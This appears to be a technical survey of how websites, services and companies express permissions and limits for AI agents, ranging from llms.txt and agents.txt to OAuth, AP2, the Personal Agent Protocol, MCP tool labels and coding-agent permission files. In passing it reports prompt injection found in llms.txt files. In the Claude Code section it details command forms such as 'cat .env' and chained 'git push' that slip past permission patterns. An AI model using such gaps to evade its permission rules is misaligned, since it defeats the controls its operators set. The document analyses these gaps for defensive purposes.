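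Some evidence of how often site owners try to manipulate AI models comes from llms.txt, a different file that websites publish for models to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files and reports promotional instructions, such as never to mention competitors, in 102. Ten files matched patterns for severe prompt injection, meaning text written to take over a model's behaviour, but only four of these were genuine. One told the model to bark like a dog. The search used fixed phrases and probably missed some cases. Attackers would also have more to gain from a permission file that agents read before spending money.

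Marro and colleagues' tools show that developers can implement the format, but their paper doesn't report any test of whether agents obey it. The guidelines are less certain to work than the browser check, because some models in Lee and Lee's ODRL experiment broke a duty written in the prompt.

### Several formats called ai.txt and agents.txt

Other proposals use the names ai.txt and agents.txt, and each name covers several incompatible formats.

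*ai.txt* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language that can also attach rules to individual page elements. Its 14 actions cover what an AI system does with content, such as summarising it, translating it or training on it. The hotel could forbid summaries of its guest reviews, or allow them and instruct the AI system to mention each review's date, but it couldn't write a rule about clicking, submitting a form or paying.

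Song and colleagues suggest that developers either build the rules into the agent's software or put them in the prompt. Software can block summaries if the agent calls a separate function to produce them, but a chatbot often summarises a page while writing an answer. The researchers report that the model GPT-4o rarely broke rules in the prompt in early experiments, but they give no figures.

*AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, defines an ai.txt file that covers training, scraping, indexing and caching. The file can also state licence terms and rate limits for named agents, and Cardillo intends it to carry AIPREF's terms once they are stable. If the site owner doesn't mention training, it is refused by default. The company Spawning had already published a different ai.txt in 2023, for opting out of text and data mining.

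*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agents.txt format in which the rules depend on how an agent identifies itself. The agent states in its requests which product it is, whom it represents and its purpose, and the server applies the matching part of the file. In the paper's example, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process), while a training crawler needs a licence.

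Bandara and colleagues' format depends partly on agents' honesty, although they write that it is "not an honor system" because the server enforces the rules. The server can enforce a rate limit, but it chooses the limit based on the purpose the agent declares. The proposed cryptographic signatures make it harder to impersonate another company's agent, but they can't prove a purpose, so a company could declare `personal-use` and then train a model on the pages. The example file also has a section for malicious bots, which are unlikely to identify themselves as such.

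*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) instead proposes a file that lists what agents can do on a site. Each entry gives an action, the web address of the interface that performs it, the sign-in method and a rate limit. The file can set different rules for different agents, but these rely on the name in each agent's requests, which any program can copy. Cardillo treats the file as advice to agents and requires servers to enforce its limits independently, a safeguard that Marro and colleagues leave to each site.

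Cardillo's format uses the same address as the one from Bandara and colleagues, `/.well-known/agents.txt`, so an agent can't tell from the address which format it will find. An older draft, also called AGENTS.TXT, expired in April 2026, and both of Cardillo's drafts will expire on 14 December unless a new version replaces them.

Only one of these formats has a field for the confirmation rule that Shopify wanted:

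| Format | At most 10 bookings an hour | Human confirmation | Separate rules for different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Yes, per agent instance | Yes | No |
| ai.txt language (2025) | No | No | By name |
| ai.txt Internet-Draft (2026) | Only a general request limit | No | By name |
| agents.txt with identification | Only a limit on the amount of text | No | By type of agent and stated purpose |
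| agents.txt Internet-Draft (2026) | Yes, for a booking interface | No | By name |

### llms.txt and Shopify's agents.md

Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt in 2024 as a short guide to a site's most important pages, so that a model doesn't have to work through the whole site. It doesn't grant or forbid anything, though people sometimes mistake it for a permission file because of its name. Of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl analysed, 6.59% contain policy language such as rate limits or copyright notices. In 32 files, the owners claimed to refuse Common Crawl's own crawler. Common Crawl's staff could check robots.txt for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler there.

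Shopify has moved its instructions for agents into a text file called agents.md. Standards Manual's *Agent Instructions*, from a live shop, include the rule "Checkout requires human approval" and direct agents to an MCP endpoint where they can search, fill a cart and start a purchase. Girton College Shop's *Agent Instructions* also require the buyer to approve every payment. A model still has to interpret the rule, which is written in prose, but the purchase goes through a defined checkout interface, where a server could refuse payment until the buyer approves it.

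Shopify writes a default agents.md file for its merchants, and its *agents.md.liquid* explains how they can replace it with their own. In the forum thread *Llms.txt and agents.md*, merchants and app developers complained that Shopify had redirected their customised llms.txt files to agents.md without announcing it. A platform of this size can set a rule for many shops at once, but it can just as easily move or replace rules the shops wrote themselves.

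### How many sites and agents use these files?

No one seems to have published a count of sites with agent-permissions.json or either current version of agents.txt. Marro and colleagues don't name any commercial agent that reads their file. Jesus and Morrison's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes Cloudflare's scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, which doesn't appear to have covered these formats. After filtering out sites such as ad servers, Cloudflare found robots.txt on 78% of the remaining sites and Content Signals on 4%. Two newer formats that describe a site's services to agents, MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs, appeared on fewer than 15 sites in total.

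A count reported by PPC Land gives a rough idea of how many sites use ai.txt. Originality.ai, a company that tracks more than 3 million sites, found 397 files with that name in May 2026, up from four in June 2025. It also found 36,120 llms.txt files.

Agents might not read the permission file a site publishes. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that 97% of the llms.txt files in its study received no requests in May 2026. A hotel that publishes agent-permissions.json can check its server logs to see whether any agent has fetched the file.

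## Recording what a user has allowed: tokens, mandates and sign-in protocols

A site permission file gives the same rules to every visiting agent, so it can't show a hotel that a particular traveller has given a particular agent 30 days' permission to book rooms and spend up to 300 euros. The agent needs a record of that permission that the hotel can check, and most formats for such records build on OAuth.

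### How OAuth issues a token

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012 as *RFC 6749* (Hardt, 2012). Before OAuth, people often had to give an application their password if they wanted it to use their account. With OAuth, the hotel-booking agent gets a token instead:

1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the hotel's authorisation server, which handles sign-in and consent. The request identifies the agent and lists the scopes it wants, for example `reservations.read` and `rooms.book`.
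2. The traveller signs in on the hotel's own page, sees what the agent is asking for and accepts.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent's application with a one-time code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token. In current practice it also sends a secret that matches its first request, so a thief who copies the code can't use it.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The hotel's booking system checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and has the right scope.

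An agent with only the `reservations.read` permission can't book a room, even if a malicious web page causes it to try, because the last step happens on the hotel's side.

Access tokens often last about an hour. The agent may also get a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the traveller again. If the traveller withdraws the grant, the hotel cancels the refresh token. But many systems check only an access token's signature and expiry date, without asking the authorisation server whether the grant still exists. An agent that submits 10 forms an hour and has a one-hour token could submit 10 more bookings after the traveller had withdrawn permission.

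### Why a scope means nothing at the next service

Under RFC 6749, each authorisation server defines its own scopes. Google's scope for reading email is `gmail.readonly`, and Microsoft's is `Mail.Read`. A program can't determine from these names that the two scopes grant roughly the same access, so a developer has to look up both and code the match into the agent. Google's scope also covers the user's mail settings, for which Microsoft has a separate scope.

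Scopes are also poor at expressing amounts. The hotel could define a scope called `rooms.book.max300`, but it would need another scope for a traveller who wants a limit of 250 euros.

### Writing the 300-euro limit with RFC 9396

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9396, addresses the problem with amounts. It lets an application send structured data, called authorisation details, instead of or alongside scopes. The hotel agent could ask for this:

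```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://hotel.example/room-booking",
    "locations": ["https://api.hotel.example/"],
    "actions": ["book"],
    "max_price_per_booking": {
      "amount": "300.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "includes_tax": true
    },
    "approval": "each_booking",
    "valid_until": "2026-12-31"
  }]
}
```

The hotel's server shows these limits on its consent page, and the traveller accepts them once. The booking system then compares each booking with the stored limits, so it accepts a room for 280 euros and refuses one for 320. To enforce the `approval` rule, the hotel can send the traveller back to its own page before each booking. The agent can't fake that approval, but the traveller has to be available each time.

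RFC 9396 requires only the `type` field. It also defines a few optional fields, including `locations` and `actions`, but the hotel had to define its own fields for price, approval and expiry and explain them in its description of the type.

If the agent sends the same request to another hotel group that doesn't support this type, that group's server must refuse it. This is safe, but the traveller then can't set the limit there. Several hotel groups could agree on one type so that the same request works at all of them. RFC 9396 doesn't create a central list of types, though, so each industry has to agree on shared types itself. Payments are an obvious candidate, and one of the RFC's main examples is a bank transfer with an amount and a recipient.

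The structured format also makes it harder to pass on authority in a narrower form. Suppose the booking agent hires a second agent and gives it a lower limit. Another OAuth extension, token exchange, lets the first agent swap its token for one that the second agent can use. With scopes, the server can check that everything in the new list was also in the old one. But whether a new limit of 250 euros before tax is narrower than 300 euros including tax depends on the tax rate. With tax, the new limit comes to 275 euros at a rate of 10% and 312.50 euros at 25%. RFC 9396 has no general method for comparing limits like these, so the designers of each type have to supply one.

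OAuth also gives each service its own grant. If the traveller wants to spend at most 1,000 euros on a trip, the agent's own software or the company that handles the payments has to keep the total, because neither the hotel nor the airline can see what the agent has spent with the other.

### Which agent, acting for whom?

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the application that received it, but the same application may run agents for a million people, with different models and tools. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on it, with more information about the agent. The design uses three tokens:

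- The **user's ID token** comes from a sign-in provider and identifies the traveller.
- The **agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, its limits and who is responsible for it.
- The **delegation token** refers to the other two and states what the traveller has allowed this agent to do, and for how long.

A hotel that receives all three can check that the traveller authorised this agent and record who was responsible for a booking. It could also refuse agents that lack some safeguard, provided it trusts whoever issued the agent's ID token, since the token doesn't guarantee that its description of the agent is true.

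South and colleagues considered letting users write an agent's limits in ordinary language, but they didn't want enforcement to depend on an AI model's reading of a sentence. They suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into structured rules, which a person can review and ordinary software can enforce. Without that review, a mistranslation would become a validly signed grant of permission. The proposal relies on existing formats for the rules' language and vocabulary.

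### AP2: what the user signs when an agent pays

Payments need stronger evidence of the user's permission than most actions do, because someone has to bear the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing. Existing payment systems are designed for a human to initiate each payment directly, so it is unclear who is liable when an agent does it instead. AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, addresses this by recording the user's agreement in mandates, which are digitally signed statements about a purchase.

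The first version, from September 2025, handled a purchase differently depending on whether the user was present. If the traveller is looking at the phone when the agent finds a room, the hotel puts the room, price and expiry time into a Cart Mandate and signs it, committing itself to those terms. The traveller then sees the final offer and approves it by signing with a key stored on the phone. This signature covers both the cart and the payment details, so changing either later would invalidate it.

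A Payment Mandate carries information to the card network and the bank, including whether an agent took part and whether the user was present. If the traveller later disputes a non-refundable booking, the parties can look up the exact rate the traveller signed for.

If the traveller is asleep when a room becomes available, the agent relies on an Intent Mandate the traveller signed beforehand. In Google's sample code for the first version, this mandate had fields for a description of the purchase in ordinary language, the permitted merchants, product numbers, an expiry date, whether the purchase must be refundable, and whether the user must confirm the final cart.

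One of these fields can record the finance department's ban on non-refundable rates. There was no field for a maximum price, so the 300-euro cap had to go into the description. A signature proves that the traveller agreed to "a room for up to 300 euros", but it's still unclear whether a 295-euro room with a 20-euro city tax is within the limit. The merchant could ask the traveller to return and confirm the purchase, but that loses some of the benefit of signing in advance.

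AP2 is better for showing afterwards what someone agreed to buy. It doesn't cover the rest of the hotel agent's work, such as reading reservations, so the agent would still need an OAuth token or something similar.

### The Personal Agent Protocol: from discovery to sign-in

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, covers everything a consumer's agent does with a company, from finding the company to acting in the customer's account. Meta and Sierra lead the protocol. Meta makes a personal agent for consumers called Muse, while Sierra sells companies AI agents that deal with their customers.

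They announced it on 6 October 2026 and published draft 0.1 three days later. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, according to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder.

A company that takes part in the Personal Agent Protocol publishes a file at `/.well-known/poppy.json` that identifies its sign-in server and lists its interfaces for agents. In an example on the protocol's website, an agent called Atlas reads this file and then checks that the sign-in server also lists the company's domain. This check prevents a website from claiming another company's sign-in server as its own.

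The agent first opens a guest session, in which it can do things that need no account, such as checking whether a room is free. If it needs the traveller's reservations, the traveller signs in through OAuth on the hotel's page. Some companies may instead let the agent sign in with the user's email address and password. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, written by Charles (2026) for the company Datalayer, describes a software kit for draft 0.1 that keeps protected input, such as a password, from ever reaching an AI model. The kit also ties each token to a cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. It gives each company a different identifier for the user, so companies can't use the identifier to match their records.

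The same session continues when the agent moves between the company's API, its website and a conversation with the company's AI agent. On the website, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, so the company can apply the user's limits to each page. This would help sites tell an agent in the user's browser from the user, but only if the agent chooses to take part. The hotel would also have to add permission checks to web pages built for people who may do anything in their own accounts. If it forgets to check permissions on the cancellation page, a read-only agent could cancel a booking.

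### From "read" and "write" to each company's own permissions

The read and write permissions in draft 0.1 were named `poppy:read` and `poppy:write` everywhere, so an agent could present the same choice at every company. But the permissions were very coarse. A traveller who wanted the agent to book rooms had to give it write access, which could also let it cancel reservations or change the account's address. In October, the tracker site poppy.md listed finer limits as future work.

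Version 1.0 has finer permissions, and companies choose the names. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, reproduces an example from the specification. Applied to the hotel, the relevant part of the file could look like this:

```json
{
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "reservations:read": "See your reservations",
      "rooms:book": "Book rooms in your name"
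    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "reservations:read": {
        "changes": "none",
        "personal_data": true
      },
      "rooms:book": {
        "changes": "irreversible",
        "personal_data": true
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The traveller can now allow bookings without allowing every other change. However, another hotel might call the same permission `stays:create`, which brings back the old problem with OAuth scopes. The hints partly make up for this, because an agent that has never seen `rooms:book` can still read that the action is irreversible and ask the traveller before using it. Like MCP's tool labels, these hints depend on the company describing its own service accurately.

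Neither `rooms:book` nor its hints let the traveller set a 300-euro cap. The agent's software could enforce the cap instead, or the traveller could check the price before approving each booking.

### Approving one operation at a time

Datalayer's kit supports this second method through an extension called Operations. The company proposes an important action as an operation with a revision number, and the user approves that exact revision. If the hotel offers room 214 for 280 euros and then raises the price to 310, the earlier approval doesn't cover the new offer because it is a new revision. This avoids ODRL's ambiguity about how many bookings one approval covers.

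It also lets the traveller catch mistakes that no general rule would have covered, such as a booking for the wrong month. But it interrupts the traveller each time, and people who have to approve dozens of operations may stop reading them.

According to Park, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the protocol's roadmap in November. Until they are added, a company can record that someone approved revision 3, but the protocol doesn't give the company the kind of user signature that AP2 provides. The hotel's own records may be enough for a room booking, but a bank would probably want more before it let an agent move a large sum.

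### Who backs the protocol, and who can use it?

The companies Sierra named at launch included Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, but not Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon. By the release of version 1.0 there were more than 100 "design partners", and Park reports that the logos on display included OpenAI's and Visa's. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor sits on OpenAI's board. A logo doesn't show that a company's agent supports the protocol, and in describing the release Park mentions only Muse as a personal agent that supports it by default.

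Muse looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits, and Shopify publishes the file automatically for all its merchants. Lane (2026) aptly titled a late November post about the protocol *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. Two companies' decisions brought Poppy to a very large number of users and shops within weeks, whereas no commercial agent is known to read agent-permissions.json.

The other early uses are at different stages. Mercury, which offers online banking, lets customers use an agent to check balances, sort spending and request transfers, but it sends a transfer only after the request passes the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and find an existing booking from its number and the passenger's surname. Members of its loyalty programme can ask an agent to find an upgrade and must approve it before paying, but completing a purchase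 within the conversation is still in development. The announcement also lists the lender Synchrony as a live partner but describes it as exploring what agents could do. Park sensibly reads this as a plan rather than a finished product.

The claim about Shopify also needs qualifying. On 17 November Park opened the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury, and all four used version 0.4. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 can't use those files. Lane counts four drafts in a month, which suggests that the files were left over from the last draft before 1.0.

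Nobody else seems to have published such a check. Four files are too few to show how many shops were behind, and the check doesn't show whether Shopify has since updated them. The version number is in the file, so anyone can check a particular shop in a few seconds. For now, it is practical for an agent's developer to support both versions. This is easy for Meta, which has followed the protocol from the beginning, but a newcomer who implements only the published standard could reasonably expect that to be enough.

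Version 1.0 also lets industries add features through extensions without changing the core protocol. Shopify helped write the first extension, which is for commerce. The protocol has an open-source licence (Apache 2.0), so other companies can implement it without Sierra's or Meta's permission.

### The competing protocols and drafts

poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares the protocol with its neighbours. A2A carries messages between agents. UCP and ACP deal with shopping and payment, and Visa's TAP proves an agent's identity. Poppy is about whether a customer has allowed an agent to act in an account and how far that permission goes. PACT, which the company Decagon launched on the same day, addresses the same problem. The tracker expects some of these protocols to merge or fade, which seems likely given how many a single purchase could involve.

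Several people have also submitted drafts on agent authorisation to the IETF. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) adds structured claims about the agent and its task to an OAuth token. For example, a capability claim might allow the action `search.web` up to 50 times an hour on a list of permitted domains. Other claims can record which actions need a person's approval and how many times one agent has passed authority to another. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

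AAuth, a proposal by OAuth 2.0 editor Dick Hardt, identifies each agent by its own cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with this key, so a service can recognise it without prior registration. *Agent Operation Authorization* focuses on evidence that links a person's confirmation to the particular operation the agent may carry out.

*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) describes a protocol in which authority starts with a person and passes from agent to agent through signed mandates. It is unrelated to the Personal Agent Protocol, which has the same initials. Agents disclose only the information that a transaction needs, and the protocol works without a central registry or a trusted third party. A small company might welcome that independence, but a hotel would still need some reason to trust a mandate from an agent it has not dealt with before. Baur's draft expires on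 31 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

The main formats differ in several ways that matter to a traveller or a hotel:

| Format | What carries the grant | Who names the actions | Can an agent pass on less than it has? | How the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | A token from the service's server | Each service | Yes, a token with fewer scopes | Expiry or revocation |
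| RFC 9396 | An OAuth token with structured limits | The designer of each type | Only if the type defines how to compare limits | Expiry or revocation |
| AP2, first version | A mandate signed by the user | AP2, for purchases only | No field for this | Expiry date in the mandate |
| Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 | OAuth tokens from the company's server | Each company | An agent can narrow its own token | The user or the company revokes it |
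| AAP | An OAuth token with claims about the agent | Each deployment | Yes, and never more than it has | Expiry or revocation |

These formats all have a way to identify the parties, protection against forgery, and an end to the grant. Developers can reuse much of the software for these features because so many of the formats build on OAuth. How the formats name the actions a user has allowed is less settled. An agent booking rooms at ten hotel groups may need ten sets of action names, even if all ten groups use the same sign-in protocol.

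AP2 has a shared vocabulary because it covers only one kind of action. Draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol had one because it used only two words, and its designers dropped them when companies needed more detail. A single vocabulary for every action on the web therefore looks unlikely, and an extension for one industry is more realistic. If hotels agreed on the meaning of "book" and added a field for the maximum price including tax, a traveller could set the 300-euro limit the same way at each one.

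## Giving the same limits to agents from different vendors

An OAuth token or a mandate limits an agent at the service that receives it, but much of what agents do never reaches such a service. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, can often open files and run commands there with the developer's permissions.

Suppose a company uses coding agents from three vendors and wants to write two rules once and have all the agents follow them. The agents must never read `.env`, a file where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. They must also ask before publishing code, which usually means running `git push` to upload it to a shared repository.

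### What MCP tool labels can express

Many coding agents can call tools through MCP, so its tool labels are an obvious place to start. MCP calls them annotations, and four of them concern risk:

| Label | What the tool's developer claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
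| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | Yes |

Neither of the company's rules fits these labels well. A tool that opens files is read-only whichever file it opens, so no label separates `.env` from the rest. Uploading code usually adds to a repository without deleting anything, so the developer of a `git_push` tool could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. The company would then have to require approval for every tool that changes something and deals with outside systems, including tools that post comments.

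Each label also describes one tool in isolation. Reading a password is much more dangerous if the agent has also read text written by an attacker and has a way to send data out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. In March 2026 they counted five open proposals for new labels or related features, some of which would help an application detect when a session has all three parts.

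### Missing labels, wrong labels and agents that ignore them

Many tools have no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those in MCP's official registry that run on the user's own computer. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools they offered had no labels. Developers seem to label either all of a server's tools or none, since 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had none.

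Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools on servers hosted online and found that only 26% had none. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. Filled-in labels can also be uninformative. `destructiveHint` is meaningful only if a tool isn't read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools met that condition and had a value for it.

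Wrong labels are harder to count because someone has to compare each label with the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models read the code of tools sampled from 1,000 registry projects and decide which were destructive, meaning that they could, for example, delete data irreversibly, send messages or move money. They estimate that about 5% of the destructive tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that their search software had missed. Some of these labels may be defensible, because human checkers found that the models had called a few reversible actions destructive.

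Even a correct label often has no effect. Yao and colleagues traced what 41 open-source programs do by default when a model calls an MCP tool. Only Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, used the destructive label to decide whether to ask the user for approval. It runs a tool without asking only if the tool is labelled read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed to outside systems, so it would ask about a correctly labelled `git_push`. Seven other programs ask before ordinary calls whatever the label. Another 32, including the coding agent Cline, have no approval step by default, so they would run the same tool without asking.

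Yao and colleagues also checked the documentation of seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding these products lowered the share of pairings between an application and a destructive tool that had no enforced approval from 60.7% to 47.5%, which is about what one would expect if all seven prompt for approval by default.

If every application asked the user for approval unless a label declared the tool safe, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. But for tools that looked risky and turned out to be harmless, the share of pairings in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

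A company can get better labels by choosing tools from a reviewed catalogue. OpenAI checks the labels on submitted plugins and lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a notice in which OpenAI asks for an explicit value for every label, with a justification based on what the tool does. The review gives developers a reason to label carefully, but only for tools they want in OpenAI's catalogue.

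Rules that refer to tools by name can also become outdated. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. If a server renames `git_push` to `publish_branch`, a rule about `git_push` no longer has any effect.

### Agent Cards list skills, not limits

The A2A protocol, which agents use to send each other tasks, has its own description format, the Agent Card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as a manifest of the agent's identity, capabilities, skills and security requirements. Other programs can usually find it at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`.

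A card might list "publish a release" as a skill so that other agents can send it that task. The card doesn't show whether the company lets the agent publish without approval, or which files the agent may read. The security requirements cover how callers must sign in, so they limit the callers and not the agent. Storyteq, a company that documents its own agents' cards, tells readers not to expect fields for tools or permissions.

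Skills are also hard to compare across vendors because developers describe them in their own words. The only skill on a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation has the description "Say hi." One release agent could call a skill "publish" while another calls the same skill "deploy", and a rule that names only one of those words would not cover both agents.

### The two rules in Claude Code's format

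Since the shared protocols don't cover the company's rules, it has to use each agent's own permission settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps them in `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Read(./.env)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push:*)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git:*)"]
  }
}
```

The `Read` tool opens files, and the `Bash` tool runs commands. The text in brackets is a pattern that the file name or command has to match. The last line is meant to let the agent use Git's many harmless commands without asking.

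*agent-perms*, an open-source project that converts permission files between coding agents, accepts this format and documents how it interprets the rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, whatever their order in the file. `git push origin main` matches both an ask rule and an allow rule, so the agent asks. In the project's standard mode, the agent also asks if no rule matches.

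This looks like what the company wanted. But applying the documented patterns literally gives some surprising results:

| What the agent tries | What the company wants | Literal result |
|---|---|---|
| Open `.env` with `Read` | Refuse | Refuse |
| `cat .env` | Refuse | Ask |
| `git push origin main` | Ask | Ask |
| `git push` | Ask | Allow |
| `git status && git push` | Ask | Allow |
| `git -C shop push` | Ask | Allow |

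A ban on `Read` doesn't stop `cat` from printing a file's contents, because `cat` runs through `Bash`. The plain `git push` gets through because, according to *agent-perms*, the pattern `git push:*` requires a space and more text after those words. The next command starts with `git status` and joins a second command to it on the same line. The last one has an option before the word `push` that tells Git to work in another folder. All three Git commands miss the ask rule and match the broad allow rule.

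Products that accept the same file can differ on each of these points. An agent that splits the line at `&&` and checks both halves would ask about the push, but one that treats the line as a single command wouldn't.

The broad allow rule causes most of the problems, even though the *agent-perms* sample file contains the same rule. Allowing only exact commands such as `git status` and leaving everything else to the default would be safer. All three pushes would then prompt a question, but there would also be more questions about harmless commands. To block all access to `.env`, the company has to store the file where the agent can't open it or run the agent in a sandbox that hides it.

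### What a converter loses: Codex, OpenCode and Crush

With *agent-perms*, a team writes one file, `.agents/permissions.json`, and has software translate it for each agent. In this file, Claude Code's `Read(./.env)` becomes a rule with separate fields for the tool, the pattern and the outcome. A rule can also depend on the current folder or on the branch, which is a parallel version of the code. The project rates its own conversions:

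| Agent | How its settings work | Conversion | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Rules with a tool and a pattern | Lossless | Nothing |
| OpenCode | Allow, ask or deny for each tool | Nearly lossless | Some of OpenCode's own tools |
| Codex | Named profiles and a sandbox | Nearly lossless | Detailed approval settings |
| Crush | A list of allowed tools | Lossy | Bans and patterns |

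Two approaches can be very different even when a converter scores well, as with Codex. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, however the agent writes the command. In the shared file, the sandbox settings control which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access. Turning off network access would block every form of `git push`, but it would also stop the agent from downloading software libraries, and nobody would be asked for approval. None of these settings can stop the agent from reading an individual file. Codex also has finer approval settings, but the shared format can't represent them, so the company would have to write them by hand.

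Converting a shared policy file to Crush can make the policy more permissive. If the file allows reading in general but bans reading `.env`, Crush's list can include the file-reading tool but not the exception, so the ban disappears. A cautious converter would leave out any tool that has a ban attached, or stop and report that it can't translate the rule.

The project also has a background program that syncs changes in both directions between the shared file and the agents' own files. This is convenient, but it can spread a mistake. If a developer allows `npm publish`, which uploads a software package, in one agent's file, the program could copy that permission to the other agents, although a ban in the shared file would still override it. A company that wants central control should sync changes only from the shared file to the agents.

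Code editors can check the shared file for errors because its schema is in SchemaStore, a public catalogue. None of the four agents in the table is known to read the file directly, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many teams use it.

### Agent Definition Language: permissions as part of an agent's description

Nederveld (2026), in *Agent Definition Language (ADL)*, proposes a file that describes a whole agent, including its model, its tools, the sensitivity of its data and its permissions. The parts that matter for the company's two rules could look like this:

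```json
{
  "tools": [{
    "name": "publish_code",
    "description": "Upload commits to the shared repository.",
    "requires_confirmation": true
  }],
  "permissions": {
    "filesystem": {
      "allowed_paths": [
        {"path": "/work/shop/**", "access": "read_write"}
      ],
      "denied_paths": ["/work/shop/.env"]
    },
    "execution": {
      "allowed_commands": ["npm"],
      "allow_shell": false
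    }
  }
}
```

The rule for `.env` is stronger here than in Claude Code's format. It applies to the file system rather than to one tool, so the software that runs the agent has to block the file however the agent tries to open it. Software that can't enforce a kind of permission must warn the user and should refuse to run the agent unless the user accepts the risk. Anything the permissions file doesn't grant is forbidden, and a ban overrides a permission.

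A rule that the agent must ask before publishing code is harder to express, because ADL matches commands only by name. The company can allow `git` or leave it out, but it can't treat `git push` differently from `git status`. Only tools can require confirmation, not permissions, so the example leaves out `git` and adds a `publish_code` tool. The company would then have to provide tools for the harmless Git commands as well. Allowing `npm`, perhaps to run tests, also allows `npm publish`, so the agent can still publish code without asking.

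Vendors can add their own fields to an ADL file under `extensions`. Other vendors' software must preserve those fields but may ignore them. If one vendor adds an "ask" setting for commands there, the file remains valid everywhere, but the setting may work only in that vendor's agent.

Nederveld is the draft's only author, and its March version was set to expire on 19 September 2026. No major coding agent is known to use ADL.

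### Agent Identity Protocol: one policy in front of every agent

Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, avoid conversion by moving enforcement out of the agents. A proxy, a program that sits between the agents and their MCP servers, checks each tool call against a policy and then forwards it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The tool names come from the servers and not from the agents' vendors, so one set of rules can work for all three. It could look like this:

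```yaml
agentId: reg.example.com/agent-1
mode: enforce
tools:
  allowed: [read_file, git_push]
  rules:
    - tool: read_file
      action: allow
      args:
        path:
          pattern: '^(?!.*\.env$).*$'
    - tool: git_push
      action: ask
hitl:
  approvers: [lead@example.com]
  timeout_seconds: 300
  on_timeout: deny
```

The pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. It accepts any path that doesn't end in `.env`. If the agent calls `git_push`, the proxy notifies the approver and refuses the call if the approver doesn't answer within five minutes. The proxy also refuses calls to any tool that isn't on the allowed list.

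The draft has an error that affects this policy. The company might add a pattern to `git_push` to restrict the agent's uploads to the company's own repository. The draft requires the proxy to check such patterns before forwarding a call, but its step-by-step procedure sends calls marked `ask` straight to the approver without this check. The approver would then have to notice a wrong address unaided.

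It's also unclear whether the company can keep a single file. One sentence in the draft states that a policy file corresponds to one agent, but the next allows a file to apply to several.

The larger limitation is that the proxy can check only the calls that pass through it. Coding agents usually have built-in tools for opening files and running commands, and these don't go through an MCP server. An agent could run `git push` in its own shell without the proxy receiving a request. The company would have to switch off the built-in tools, if the vendor allows that, or restrict them separately in each agent.

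An earlier version of the protocol, by Arango (2026), also calls its file an AgentPolicy, but its fields are different. The list of permitted tools is `allowed_tools` in one and `tools.allowed` in the other, so software written for one version won't work with the other's files. Unlike the later draft, the earlier version lets a rule include a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input format, and the proxy blocks the tool if the fingerprint changes. This would catch many of the silent changes in *Same Name, Different Server*.

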